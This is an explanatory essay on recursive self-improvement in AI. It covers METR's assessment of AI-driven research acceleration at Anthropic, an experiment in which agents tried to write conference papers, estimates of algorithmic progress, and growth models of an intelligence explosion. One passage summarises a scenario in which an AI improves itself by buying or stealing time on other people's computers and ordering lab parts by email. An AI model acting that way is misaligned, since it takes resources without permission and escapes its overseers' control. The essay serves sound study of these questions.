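Definitions of recursive self-improvement vary just as much. In CityNews' *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* (2026), the computer scientist John Thickstun observes that people have for years used each generation of models to write code for the next. Under a broad definition, this is already recursive self-improvement. A stricter definition requires a model to design its successor alone, which has not happened yet.

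### Outside checks on Anthropic

METR has tested Anthropic's models and also examined its evidence. In May 2026 METR criticised a report in which Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its staff used the model. METR thought the survey was too small, the answer options were too coarse, and the questions were poorly framed. METR's earlier research had also shown how hard it is to get accurate answers to such questions. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no".

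METR still agreed with the conclusion, because other evidence suggested that the model couldn't automate research. Anthropic had used the survey to show what Claude couldn't do, so METR's criticism doesn't imply that Claude was less capable than the company believed. METR also objected that Anthropic had overlooked an intermediate case, in which AI greatly speeds up research but can't yet do all of it.

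For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, METR spent eleven weeks examining internal data and interviewing staff. It estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at well-defined tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) gives METR's range as 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI, but considered that figure very uncertain. If both central estimates are right, progress without the extra help from AI would have been about 1.2 times as fast as before.

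METR was confident that a faster increase in training compute did not explain the acceleration, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Better methods, or better use of the same hardware, must account for most of it.

Employees thought they had sped up far more. In informal polls, they estimated that the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive. METR regarded the polls as very weak evidence, partly because people answered with little effort. But the two figures don't necessarily conflict. If 55% of the work went 12 times as fast and the rest didn't speed up at all, the whole would go twice as fast:

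1 ÷ (0.45 + 0.55 ÷ 12) ≈ 2.

The finding went against some expectations. METR's own team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. In August, Anthropic had reported that its research was significantly faster but probably not twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). METR concluded that this public report understated the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

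METR's estimate has weaknesses of its own. It depends on tests whose answers are easy to check, so it may exaggerate progress at other kinds of work, and growth may have been unusually slow in the earlier period. Outsiders also can't check the reasoning, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a statement in which Sam McCandlish defended the removal, writing that the details were commercially sensitive and might show other companies how to speed up. He also wrote that METR had found that AI can't yet independently make the most important contributions to training.

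AI has probably helped Anthropic improve its AI much faster, mostly as an assistant. Human brains still do part of the computation behind each new Claude.

### Six days, $3,000 and two rejections

The Darwin Gödel Machine and AlphaEvolve each had a score to improve. Researchers often don't have one, and Kirgis and colleagues wanted to know how agents would perform without one.

They borrowed the central questions of two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but not yet published, so the agents couldn't look up the answers. One paper was about the personas that language models adopt and how to control them. The other was about TabPFN, a type of model that makes predictions from tables, and how to detect when new data differs too much from the old.

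For each question, an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model, rented processors for experiments, and access to the open web. Its goal was to write a paper good enough for the conference. The original authors then graded the paper as they would a submission. Kirgis and colleagues call this a shadow evaluation.

| What the authors graded | Personas paper | TabPFN paper |
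|---|---|---|
| Quality | 2 out of 4 | 1 out of 4 |
| Clarity | 1 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
| Significance | 2 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
| Originality | 3 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
| Overall | 2 out of 6 (reject) | 1 out of 6 (strong reject) |

The agents handled the engineering well. They reviewed the literature, repaired faulty setups on rented machines and ran hundreds of experiments. People had to fix one bug in the software that ran the agents, but the agents overcame every other technical obstacle. Before the study, nine of eleven collaborators predicted that the agents would get stuck in errors they couldn't resolve.

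The agents also started with sensible ideas. Both authors said the first hypotheses resembled their own early approaches, and each paper contained minor findings that interested them.

The agents ran into trouble when they had to decide what to do with those ideas. The personas agent planned to spend 42 hours exploring three methods, but it got some encouraging results from the first and stopped exploring after five hours. The TabPFN agent rejected six approaches within 14 hours, after testing them on real tables that it had artificially altered. It then spent most of the remaining 110 hours on a paper arguing that no approach of this kind would work. Viet Nguyen, who graded it, thought this was a huge leap from a few failed attempts.

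Both agents could get criticism from AI reviewers, including a copy of the model that saw only the finished paper. In fifteen rounds, that copy never recommended acceptance, and it raised many of the objections that the human authors later made. The agents responded by narrowing their claims and adding caveats. They never started over, although they had the time and the tools.

The agents didn't cheat, however. Kirgis and colleagues read the logs and found that the agents had abandoned attractive claims when the evidence went against them.

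The researchers repeated the TabPFN project with GPT-5.6 Sol, running in OpenAI's own agent software, in case the first setup was to blame. This agent improved on the first attempt by finding a realistic dataset, but its experiments were still too small, and it made no new contribution.

They also tested self-reengineering on a small scale. After some pilot runs failed, they gave the logs to Claude Fable 5 and asked it to improve the agents' software. It made sweeping changes based on a single run and swapped rules around without fixing the underlying problems. The Darwin Gödel Machine had improved similar software with a much weaker model, but it could test each change on dozens of tasks with known answers.

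Two papers are a very small sample. The graders knew that an AI had written them and may have preferred their own approach. Several of the lead researchers disclose that they were already known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is imminent. The test was also demanding, because the original authors had spent months on their papers and the agents had to submit something even if they had found nothing worth publishing.

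These also weren't the best models available. The group couldn't test Fable 5 as a researcher because Anthropic deliberately restricts its abilities in AI research, and both Anthropic and OpenAI have since released stronger models. The scores show how agents performed in the summer of 2026, which makes them somewhat dated for such a fast-moving field.

A wider survey from the research organisation RAND, *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development* (Sarma, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), supports the same distinction between doing research and directing it. It found in October that AI was automating significant parts of AI research, but that no disclosed system set its own research agenda or designed its successors. That finding covers only disclosed systems, and Sarma and colleagues also found that the leading laboratories don't systematically report how much of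 their progress comes from ideas that AI had. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, likewise describes the public evidence as depending almost entirely on what companies choose to release.

### Missing computation, missing abilities or missing training?

If agents fail at open-ended research because they do less computation than a brain, their failures support the parity claim. Spending in the shadow evaluations allows a rough comparison with the brain. The two Claude agents used about $1,130 and $1,235 of their $3,000, according to R&D World. At the average price Sumner paid for the Bun port, each amount would buy 45 to 50 million tokens.

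A model the size of Kimi K2.5 would use about 3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP to process those tokens, which is equal to 50 minutes of a brain's computation by Carlsmith's best guess. A model with 0.9 trillion active parameters would use about a day's worth. A person who works full time on a paper for three months works about 480 hours. So the agents probably did much less computation than the people they were imitating, not counting the experiments.

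But they stopped with more than half their money left. They could check their budget at any time, and their instructions encouraged them to use it. One agent declared its work complete seven hours before the deadline, just after its own reviewer had rejected the paper again. The GPT-5.6 agent did spend its whole $3,000, in just over two days, and its paper had most of the same faults. A shortage of computation can't be the main explanation for these results.

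Computation did matter in one way, because letting the model reason at length before each step improved the results. The pilot runs used Claude Opus 4.8 without its extended reasoning, and their papers were so poor that the researchers didn't send them to the authors. Kirgis and colleagues tentatively expect that still more reasoning would help, but that more days would not.

Perhaps the agents lack an ability that people have. They knew the literature, and their AI reviewers could name the flaws in their papers, so they did not seem to lack knowledge, which is what Lenat and Feigenbaum would have looked for first. But the agents were bad at deciding which flaw was fatal. The human authors objected most strongly to the choice of data. The AI reviewers mentioned it too, among many smaller complaints, and the agents gave all the complaints similar weight. Kirgis and his colleagues disagree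 about whether to call this poor judgment, a lack of creativity, or an inability to let go of a conclusion.

Critics who say that engineering needs a whole mind could reasonably claim this as support, since the agent had excellent technical skills and failed because it lacked something more general. But what it lacked may be only a small part of what a brain does, and the logs contain no evidence that it takes a lot of computation.

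Missing training explains more of the pattern. AI companies train their agents largely on tasks that a program can check, and the agents do best on those tasks. In a project that Anthropic published in April 2026, for example, agents looked for ways to let a weak model supervise a stronger one. People chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, and the agents designed every experiment. The agents closed 97% of the gap between the worst and best possible results, while two human researchers closed 23% in about a week. The agents had roughly ten times as many working hours, and their method didn't transfer cleanly to full-sized models. Even so, agents with a clear score did very well at research that people would call open-ended.

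The wasted budgets fit this explanation too. Language models learn from text written by people, who take days to revise a paper. An agent can revise a paper hundreds of times in a few hours, but its training data contains few examples of anyone working that way, so it may stop when a person would get tired.

If training is the problem, judgment should improve as developers train for it, and there are some signs that it is improving. Anthropic took 129 moments when one of its researchers was about to go off course and asked various models what to do next. A separate copy of Claude, which could see how the work had turned out, compared each model's suggestions with what the researcher did. It preferred the model's suggestion 51% of the time for the best model of November 2025 and 64% of the time for Mythos Preview in April 2026. When the researcher's next step had been a good one, though, it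 preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time.

Anthropic admits that today's training methods may never produce good research judgment, but argues that this might not matter much. Most progress in AI comes from scaling something up, finding what breaks and fixing it, which Claude already does well. People could then spend their time on the small share of the work that sets the direction. Research would be faster, but AI would still need people in order to redesign itself.

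Training for judgment could take a lot of computation. A program can check a bug fix in minutes, whereas each attempt in the shadow evaluations took days and over $1,100 in model use, plus the cost of experiments. At that price, a hundred thousand practice attempts would cost more than $110 million. Each would also need a grade, and the AI reviewers have not yet been shown to grade reliably. They rejected both papers, as the authors did, but there was no good paper to compare, so nobody knows whether they would have recognised one.

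## Can a self-improving engineer get by on less computation?

An AI engineer that lacks the computation for such training could wait for better hardware, or it could redesign itself to need less computation. In a mailing-list message, Billy Brown (1998) doubted that redesign could replace waiting. He argued that the more advanced a technology becomes, the more work it takes to improve, and pointed to the steep rise in the human effort behind each new processor. He therefore expected a self-enhancing AI to improve in sharp jumps, with lulls while it waited for faster machines.

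Brown thought an AI would have trouble getting around this limit by designing the computers itself. A superintelligence would probably need computers built with nanotechnology, and some nanotechnology requires a decision about every atom, or about 10²² decisions per pound. Only something close to a superintelligence could do that design work.

Yudkowsky's *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013) sets out the opposite case. In its scenario, an AI gets smarter without new chip factories by rewriting its software, or by buying or stealing time on other people's computers. By the time those gains run out, it can design molecular machinery and order the parts from laboratories by email.

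In both accounts, the quick gains eventually run out. Brown and Yudkowsky disagree about how far an AI gets before then, which depends on how much computation better software can save.

### How fast software improves

In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) estimated that the training compute needed to reach a given level of capability falls about sixfold a year. They combined the results of 38 tests into one capability score for each of 179 models. They then looked at three families of Meta's LLaMA models. The developers trained the models within each family using the same methods but different amounts of compute, so comparing their scores shows how much capability extra compute adds. On average, ten times the compute added about 0.39 points.

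Leading models also improved by about 0.3 points a year for reasons other than compute. The estimate is based on the compute needed to achieve that improvement with compute alone, which is about six times as much. The estimate is very uncertain. One LLaMA family implies a fourfold yearly gain and another implies twentyfold, and the full range runs from no gain to fiftyfold.

The price of using AI has fallen faster. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) found that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75% on a test of PhD-level science for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna did as well for 0.04 cents.

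The two rates differ mainly because Ho and colleagues estimated the compute needed to train a model, while Roodman and Bye measured what customers pay to run one. Extra training, like Moonshot's, can therefore lower the price of running a model without reducing the compute needed to train it. Ho and colleagues also left out distilled models, which learn from the output of larger ones and tend to be cheap.

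Some of the fall in price doesn't come from better software. Roodman and Bye calculate that AI prices fall six times as fast as the price of computing, which implies that computing gets about 1.5 times cheaper each year. Removing the effect of cheaper computing leaves a fall of about ninefold a year. Profit margins also affect the price. The price of a new level of performance falls 75-fold a year at first but only 4.7-fold a year two years later, possibly because companies charge a premium until competitors catch up.

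The rate also varies between tests. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites a study in which the cost of solving problems fell 24.5-fold a year on one mathematics test and 3.2-fold on another.

At sixfold a year, large savings in training come quickly. Kaplan's upper limit for most Claude models of 2026 was 10²⁶ FLOP, while a brain does about 10²⁴ FLOP in thirty years on Carlsmith's best guess. The time needed to close that gap is

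log(10²⁶ ÷ 10²⁴) ÷ log 6 = 2 ÷ 0.78 ≈ 2.6 years.

By the middle of 2029, then, a developer could train a model as capable as a 2026 model with no more computation than a brain does in those thirty years. This assumes that a method saving five-sixths of the compute in a large training run saves the same fraction in a small one. Ho and colleagues made that assumption because they didn't have enough data to test it.

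### Gains that appear only at large scale

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, and their results went against it. An earlier estimate had put the total gain in training efficiency between 2012 and 2023 at 22,000-fold. Gundlach and colleagues removed well-known improvements from a small language model and measured how much more compute it needed. Together, the improvements they tested accounted for less than a tenfold gain. Adding published estimates for improvements they couldn't test brought the total to about 76-fold.

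The rest of the gain seems to depend on size. Before 2017, many language models used a design called the LSTM, which reads text one piece at a time. Transformers, the design behind today's models, then replaced it. Gundlach and colleagues trained both kinds at several sizes and found that the transformer's advantage grew with compute. It was about eightfold in their smallest comparison and 29-fold in a larger one. Extending the trend gave 77-fold at 2017 compute levels and, for an early transformer, 352-fold at 2023 levels.

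A second gain came from better balancing a model's size against the amount of text it learns from, which also matters more in large training runs. Together, the two changes account for 88%, on a logarithmic scale, of the gain that Gundlach and colleagues could reconstruct.

They also showed that a measured rate of progress can be an illusion. If a developer trains the same kind of transformer every year with more compute and never changes the method, its efficiency appears to grow by 63% a year when compared with an LSTM, but doesn't grow at all when compared with an ordinary transformer.

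The largest model in the experiments had only 29 million parameters, and the figures for 2023 extrapolate the trend to training runs hundreds of thousands of times larger. Better-tuned LSTMs might narrow the gap. The study also ends in 2023, before developers began training models to reason at length. But even if the figure of 352 is badly wrong, the advantage more than tripled within the range that Gundlach and colleagues tested.

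Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, collected several estimates of the yearly gain, including separate ones by Gundlach and colleagues for small and large training runs. The time needed to cut training compute from 10²⁶ to 10²⁴ FLOP depends heavily on which is right:

| Estimate | Yearly gain | Years to save a factor of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Small training runs | 1.5-fold | 11.4 |
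| Large training runs | 2.5-fold | 5.0 |
| Language models, 2012 to 2023 | 3-fold | 4.2 |
| Ho and colleagues | 6-fold | 2.6 |
| All training methods, a 2026 estimate | 10-fold | 2.0 |

If new methods save less computation at smaller scales, an AI that keeps reducing the computation used in its own training will find each cut harder than the last. A method that saves a factor of 100 at 10²⁶ FLOP might save only a factor of 20 at 10²⁴. Brown expected self-improvement to stall because a better system would need more hardware. On this evidence, it could also stall because the best new methods work well only on a lot of hardware.

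### When does improvement speed up?

People made most of these past gains, with larger teams and more computers every year. An AI that improved its own software would add a feedback loop, since better software would provide better or more numerous researchers. Economists describe this with a growth model:

growth rate of A = k R^λ A^(−β)

- A is the level of the software. Doubling A means that the same hardware does twice as much useful work.
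- R is the research input, such as the number of researchers at work.
- k is a constant that sets the overall pace.
- λ (lambda) measures how much extra research helps. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. It is lower if they duplicate each other's work.
- β (beta) measures how much harder improvements become as the software gets better.

Now suppose AI does all the research, running on a fixed set of computers. Doubling A lets twice as many AI researchers run, so R is proportional to A, and the growth rate is proportional to A^(λ−β). Each improvement therefore takes less time than the last if λ is greater than β, and more time if λ is smaller.

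Here is one case on each side, with λ at 0.8 and a first doubling that takes a year:

| Doubling of A | β = 0.3 | β = 1.3 |
|---|---|---|
| First | 12 months | 12 months |
| Second | 8.5 months | 17 months |
| Third | 6 months | 24 months |
| Fourth | 4.2 months | 34 months |

The AI's software is sixteen times better after about two and a half years in the first case, and after more than seven years in the second. In the first case, the model fits infinitely many doublings into 41 months, much like the speed explosion that Chalmers credits to Solomonoff, so something outside the model has to stop the doublings.

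Nobody has measured λ and β directly, but Cunningham and colleagues explain how to estimate their ratio. If software and research input have both grown steadily, λ ÷ β equals the growth rate of software divided by that of research input. They cite estimates that staff at leading AI companies grew two- to threefold a year and that the total supply of AI chips grew 3.3-fold. If salaries are about a third of the cost, as one study of model training found, research input grew about threefold a year.

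Software then has to improve more than threefold a year for λ to exceed β. Estimates of past efficiency gains fall on both sides of that threshold. At the sixfold rate of Ho and colleagues, λ ÷ β is about 1.6 and progress would speed up, but at the 2.5-fold rate for large training runs, it is about 0.8 and progress would slow down.

The researcher Tom Davidson uses the same test under another name. He defines r as the number of times the output of software research doubles when cumulative research input doubles. If r is above 1, software progress keeps accelerating on fixed hardware. He put the probability of this at 65%, according to the essay *the ai explosion might never happen*.

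Even if λ exceeds β at first, it may not continue to. Cunningham and colleagues describe "growth spurts", in which AI quickly improves only one part of a system. The other parts then limit the total gain, just as code review limits the gain from faster coding at Anthropic. Some parts also have little room to improve. For example, a program that already uses half of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as fast. These limits would produce jumps and lulls like the ones Brown predicted, but the lulls would come from a lack of new ideas rather than a lack of new computers.

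### Can more thinking replace experiments?

The simple model includes researchers but not their experiments, which in AI research are mostly training runs. Better software can let the same hardware run a thousand times as many AI researchers, but it doesn't increase the amount of hardware set aside for experiments.

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) adds a second input to the growth model:

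R = C^γ P^(1−γ)

Here C stands for thinking and P for everything physical that research needs. If P is fixed and C grows with the software, progress speeds up only if γλ is greater than β. The report takes γ to be 0.7, because labour makes up about 70% of American spending on research and development.

In the earlier fast case, where λ is 0.8 and β is 0.3, γλ is 0.56 and progress still speeds up, though less sharply. But AI research uses far more computing equipment than most research. If γ is only a third, in line with salaries' share of the cost of training models, γλ is about 0.27. That is below β, so the doublings gradually take longer.

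This formula also fixes how easily one input can stand in for the other. Economists measure that with the elasticity of substitution. At zero, the two inputs are useful only in fixed proportions, like left and right shoes. Above 1, plenty of one can make up for a shortage of the other. To see how much this matters, suppose a company gets a thousand times as much AI labour with no extra compute for experiments, and that the two inputs start with equal weight:

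| Elasticity of substitution | Increase in effective research |
|---|---|
| 0 | None |
| 0.5 | 2-fold |
| 1 | 32-fold |
| 2.58 | 330-fold |

At any elasticity below 1, there is a ceiling that no amount of thinking can break through.

A self-improving engineer could plausibly get by on less computation, because a good researcher can choose experiments more carefully, or learn from a small one what a careless colleague needs a large one to find out. But computation may still limit its progress, since ideas eventually have to be tested.

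Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure the elasticity from the spending of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. In that time, compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages. The companies responded by buying far more compute per employee, which suggests that compute can replace some of the labour. The estimated elasticity was 2.58.

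Whitfill and Wu then allowed for the growing size of AI models. An experiment may have to be nearly as large as a company's best model to teach the company anything about that model, so experiments got more expensive even as each operation got cheaper. The companies kept paying for them anyway, which suggests they had no good substitute. With this change the estimate was −0.10, which is impossible in theory but statistically indistinguishable from zero.

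The same 27 yearly observations therefore support opposite conclusions. With an elasticity above 1, an explosion on fixed hardware requires only that λ exceed β. With an elasticity below 1, it requires β to be negative, meaning that improvements get easier to find as software gets better. Whitfill and Wu consider that fairly implausible, because human researchers would then have caused an explosion on their own.

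The data are also weak. Whitfill and Wu had no separate figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute. Cunningham and colleagues cite a very different estimate, in which 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to experiments and only 10% to final training runs. The results wouldn't change much if the assumed ratio was wrong by the same factor every year, but they could if the true ratio changed over the decade.

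In the second result, experiments continue to require a lot of compute because the best models keep growing. An AI can avoid this by trying to match its present ability with less compute instead of becoming smarter. As it becomes more efficient, its experiments need less compute too. A budget of 10²⁷ FLOP allows ten full-size tests at 10²⁶ FLOP each, but a thousand at 10²⁴.

Besides experiments, research tasks that only people can do could also be a bottleneck. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) distinguishes greater efficiency, which provides more AI labour from the same hardware, from greater capability, which reduces the share of these tasks. Since research tasks depend on one another, more AI labour can't make up for a task that no AI can do. If choosing the direction of research is such a task, as the shadow evaluations suggest, an AI engineer could run on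 a hundredth of the computation and still have to wait for a person to decide what it should try.

### How strong is the loop now?

In a rough calculation for 2026, Cunningham and colleagues estimated that AI improvement would sustain itself if each extra point on a capability index maintained by the research group Epoch AI made AI research at least 15% more productive. They put the actual effect since the arrival of coding agents at about 9%, based on reports of how much AI helps engineers. The effect would therefore need to be about 1.7 times as strong. They added that it has been growing and could reach the threshold in the near future.

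Naam is more pessimistic about self-improvement. He estimates that the loop would need to be roughly 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself, partly because large increases in AI activity have produced much smaller increases in research. At OpenAI, researchers used 124 times as many tokens per person, but ran only 1.6 times as many experiments as in 2025. If the two figures cover the same period, each doubling of tokens went with about 7% more experiments.

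That comparison probably understates the help. Researchers may have used the tokens to choose better experiments, and OpenAI's supply of processors limits how many experiments they can run, however good the agents are. The comparison would fit a low elasticity of substitution, but it could equally mean that many of the tokens did little good.

One of Naam's arguments in September, according to Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, was that AI progress showed no sign of accelerating. In November, METR estimated that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled in speed, mostly because of AI. That undercuts his argument, but it doesn't refute his estimate of the loop's strength, because AI can double the speed of research once without making it keep accelerating.

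*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) explains why speed alone is a poor guide. It defines a reproduction number for AI research, like that of an infectious disease, which compares how much an improvement in AI raises the productivity of later research with how much harder further improvements become. When the number is above 1, a small gain leads to larger gains in later generations, and when it is below 1, the effect fades. A company with enough staff and computers can progress rapidly with a number below 1, while a company whose number is just above 1 may see nothing unusual for years.

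The time each generation takes also matters. Yudkowsky's example is the first nuclear reactor, built in 1942. Each neutron led on average to 1.0006 more, and the reaction doubled every two minutes. It was that slow only because a small fraction of the neutrons came out late. With the same factor and no late neutrons, it would have doubled every tenth of a second.

In AI, the delay comes from training, testing and releasing a new model. In Burtsev's model, if the reproduction number is 2 and each cycle takes half a year, a gain takes at least six months to double, however many researchers are at work. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) similarly concludes that growth can race towards infinity only if the time per generation rapidly approaches zero. In the fast case above, the doubling time would therefore shrink to the length of a training run within a few years, and could shrink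 no further unless the AI found a way to improve without one.

### Waiting for hardware

None of this helps if the improved system is too big to run. Burtsev adds a condition that restates Brown's objection as a formula:

C_required ≤ C_physical

AI can reach a given level of capability only if there is enough compute for it, along with the power and cooling to use that compute. Better software reduces the amount required, and construction increases the amount available.

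Burtsev works through an example with invented numbers. An AI far beyond broad human-level ability needs 100 times as much compute as one at that level, and usable compute grows about 28% a year. In one of his scenarios, software progress would take about 12 years to get from the first level to the second if hardware were not a limit. If the world starts with eight times the compute needed at that point, hardware reaches the required level in about 10 years and causes no delay. If it starts with only twice what is needed, hardware takes nearly 16 years and delays the more capable AI by a few years.

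The result depends heavily on how fast hardware grows. At the 3.3-fold yearly growth in AI chips that Cunningham and colleagues cite, even the second case would take just over three years, so the AI would hardly ever have to wait for hardware. Brown assumed that hardware grew independently of AI progress, but AI companies now use their revenue and investors' money to buy more of it. Cunningham and colleagues count this as a separate feedback loop, though they warn that shortages of power or capital could slow it.

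### Running an engineer and finding a better one

Most claims that AI can get by on less computation are about the finished system. Discovering that system can take vastly more computation.

Suppose a company runs a thousand AI researchers around the clock for a year, each using a model like Kimi K2.5. At 2.6 × 10¹³ FLOP/s each, including attention, their thinking takes

1,000 × 2.6 × 10¹³ FLOP/s × 3.15 × 10⁷ seconds ≈ 8 × 10²³ FLOP.

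If the company's final training run takes 10²⁶ FLOP and its experiments take nine times as much, in line with the estimate for OpenAI in 2024, the experiments take 9 × 10²⁶ FLOP, about 1,100 times as much as the AI researchers' thinking. Halving the computation each researcher uses to think would save less than a tenth of a percent of the total. Even if the researchers' model needed a hundred times as much computation, their thinking would take less than a tenth as much as the experiments.

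If that work led to a successor that took only 10²⁴ FLOP to train, the company would have used about a thousand times that amount to find it. Counting only the successor's training would make it look like proof that an AI engineer needs no more computation than a brain performs in thirty years.

An AI might have found the transformer with less computation. A computer running at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, Carlsmith's best guess for one brain, does about 3 × 10²² FLOP in a year. That is enough for three million experiments of 10¹⁶ FLOP each, roughly the size of the smallest ones that Gundlach and colleagues ran. At that size the transformer already had about an eightfold advantage, so an AI limited to small experiments could have noticed that the transformer was the better design.

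It would have had no direct way to tell that the advantage would eventually reach the hundreds. Gundlach and colleagues also point out that some methods might do worse than existing ones in small experiments but better in large ones. An AI that could run only small experiments would reject those methods.

Training the result is a separate problem. For the brain-speed computer to train a model as capable as one trained with 10²⁶ FLOP within a year, software would have to become about 3,200 times as efficient. That would take four and a half years if efficiency improved sixfold a year, or nearly nine if it improved 2.5-fold. Both estimates assume that researchers elsewhere keep using much larger machines to find the improvements, and that the improvements still work in a small training run.

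## How well did forecasts based on brain parity do?

Dividing a gap in computation by a growth rate gives a number of years, and forecasters have long done this with the brain as the target. They choose an estimate of the brain's computation, extend the trend in how much computation a computer or a dollar provides, and read off the year when the trend reaches the estimate:

years to wait = doubling time × log₂(brain's computation ÷ computation available now)

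Bostrom started from the fastest supercomputer of December 1997, which did 1.5 × 10¹² operations per second. His lower figure for the brain, 10¹⁴, was 67 times as high, or about six doublings away. Assuming a doubling every 12 to 18 months, he expected supercomputers to reach that speed between 2004 and 2008. His upper figure, 10¹⁷, was sixteen doublings away, and he expected them to reach it between 2015 and 2024.

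If the estimate of the brain's computing power is wrong by a factor of ten, the forecast date moves by only 3.3 doublings, or five years at most. The choice of computer to compare with the brain matters more. In 1998 the biggest supercomputers were already within a factor of a hundred of Moravec's figure for the brain, but he doubted that anyone would use such an expensive machine to do what a person could do. He thought humanlike machines would make economic sense only when their "brains" cost about $1,000, which he expected in the 2020s.

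The inventor Ray Kurzweil used a higher figure, 10¹⁶ calculations per second, in his 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near*. He predicted that a supercomputer would reach it by 2010 and a $1,000 computer by about 2020.

### The hardware came roughly on time

| Forecaster | Computer | Operations per second | Predicted date | Actual date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom | Fastest supercomputer | 10¹⁴ | 2004–2008 | 2005 or earlier |
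| Bostrom | Fastest supercomputer | 10¹⁷ | 2015–2024 | 2020 or earlier |
| Kurzweil | Fastest supercomputer | 10¹⁶ | 2010 | 2011 |
| Moravec | $1,000 computer | 10¹⁴ | 2020s | About half of it by 2022 |
| Kurzweil | $1,000 computer | 10¹⁶ | About 2020 | Not yet |

The last two rows depend on what counts as an operation. The RTX 4090 graphics card sold for about $1,600 in 2022 and does 8 × 10¹³ FLOP/s, or 5 × 10¹³ for each $1,000. It is several times faster with less precise numbers, which are good enough for most neural networks, so Moravec was about right. Kurzweil's forecast was 200 times too high at ordinary precision. If $1,000 buys 1.5 times as much computing each year, it won't buy 10¹⁶ FLOP/s until about 2035.

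Moravec made an earlier forecast in his 1988 book *Mind Children*. He estimated that the brain performs 10¹³ operations per second and expected both a supercomputer of that speed and human-level AI around 2010, as Yudkowsky recounts in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021). The supercomputer arrived roughly a decade early. The US Department of Energy had ordered one for delivery in 2000, according to Bostrom's postscript to his paper.

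### The abilities did not come with it

IBM's Blue Gene/L supercomputer had passed Bostrom's lower estimate of the brain's computing power by October 2005, when he noted that no dramatic breakthrough in general AI seemed to have occurred. In 2008 he still saw no such breakthrough, and gave superintelligence less than a 50% chance of arriving by 2033.

Bostrom allowed that AI researchers might have to wait up to ten more years for access to such a machine, which moves his lower date to between 2014 and 2018. He also made a "wild guess" that neuroscientists would know enough about how the brain learns by about 2012. He doubted that backpropagation, which corrects a neural network by tracing its errors backwards through its connections, would work for large networks, but developers now use it to train language models. He was right to count on networks that learn, but the learning method did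 not come from neuroscience.

Kurzweil also expected AI to come from studying brains. He thought that brain scans would lead to a working model of human intelligence by the mid-2020s, and that a computer would pass the Turing test by 2029. Language models learned to converse from text rather than from brain scans.

Moravec came closest to describing how AI systems now work. He predicted that big computers at the factory, perhaps a thousand times as powerful as the one inside a robot, would do the training, and that manufacturers would copy what was learned into many robots with modest processors. The ratio turned out to be much larger. If Moonshot spent three months training Kimi K2.5, its computers did about 100,000 times as many calculations per second as one copy of the finished model does when generating 100 tokens a second, not counting the calculations for attention.

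All three forecasters predicted hardware more accurately than AI, because chip speeds followed a trend and nobody had a similar trend to use for software. Their dates for brain-scale hardware could serve as dates for AI only if the software arrived at about the same time.

### Cotra's biological anchors

In her 2020 forecast for Open Philanthropy, Cotra accounted for the software by estimating how many FLOP it would take to train transformative AI with the methods of 2020. Transformative AI here means AI with at least as large an effect on the world as the Industrial Revolution. She also estimated the year in which a developer could afford the training.

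In *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, Cotra (2020) took 10¹⁵ FLOP/s as her central estimate for the brain and multiplied it by ten, because the neural networks of 2020 seemed less sophisticated than brains. She therefore estimated that a transformative AI system would use 10¹⁶ FLOP per "subjective second", the time it takes to process as much as a person does in one second. By comparing this with existing networks, she estimated that the system would have about 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters.

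The amount of training then depends on the effective horizon length, which is roughly how much experience it takes to tell whether a change to the network helped. Predicting the next word has a horizon of about a second. Running a research project might have one of years. For a horizon of 30 seconds, in the middle of her short range, her figures amount to something like this:

10¹⁶ FLOP per second × 30 seconds per lesson × 3 × 10¹⁴ lessons ≈ 10³² FLOP

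Cotra considered the horizon length her biggest uncertainty, so she used three ranges and added three anchors of other kinds. Epoch AI's summary of the model gives these medians and weights:

| Anchor | What it assumes about training | Median FLOP | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | As much computation as a brain does while growing up | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Short horizon | Lessons of 1 second to 17 minutes | 10³² | 15% |
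| Genome | As many parameters as the genome has bytes, with long lessons | 10³³ | 10% |
| Medium horizon | Lessons of 17 minutes to 12 days | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
| Long horizon | Lessons of 12 days to 32 years | 10³⁷ | 20% |
| Evolution | As much computation as all nervous systems since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% |

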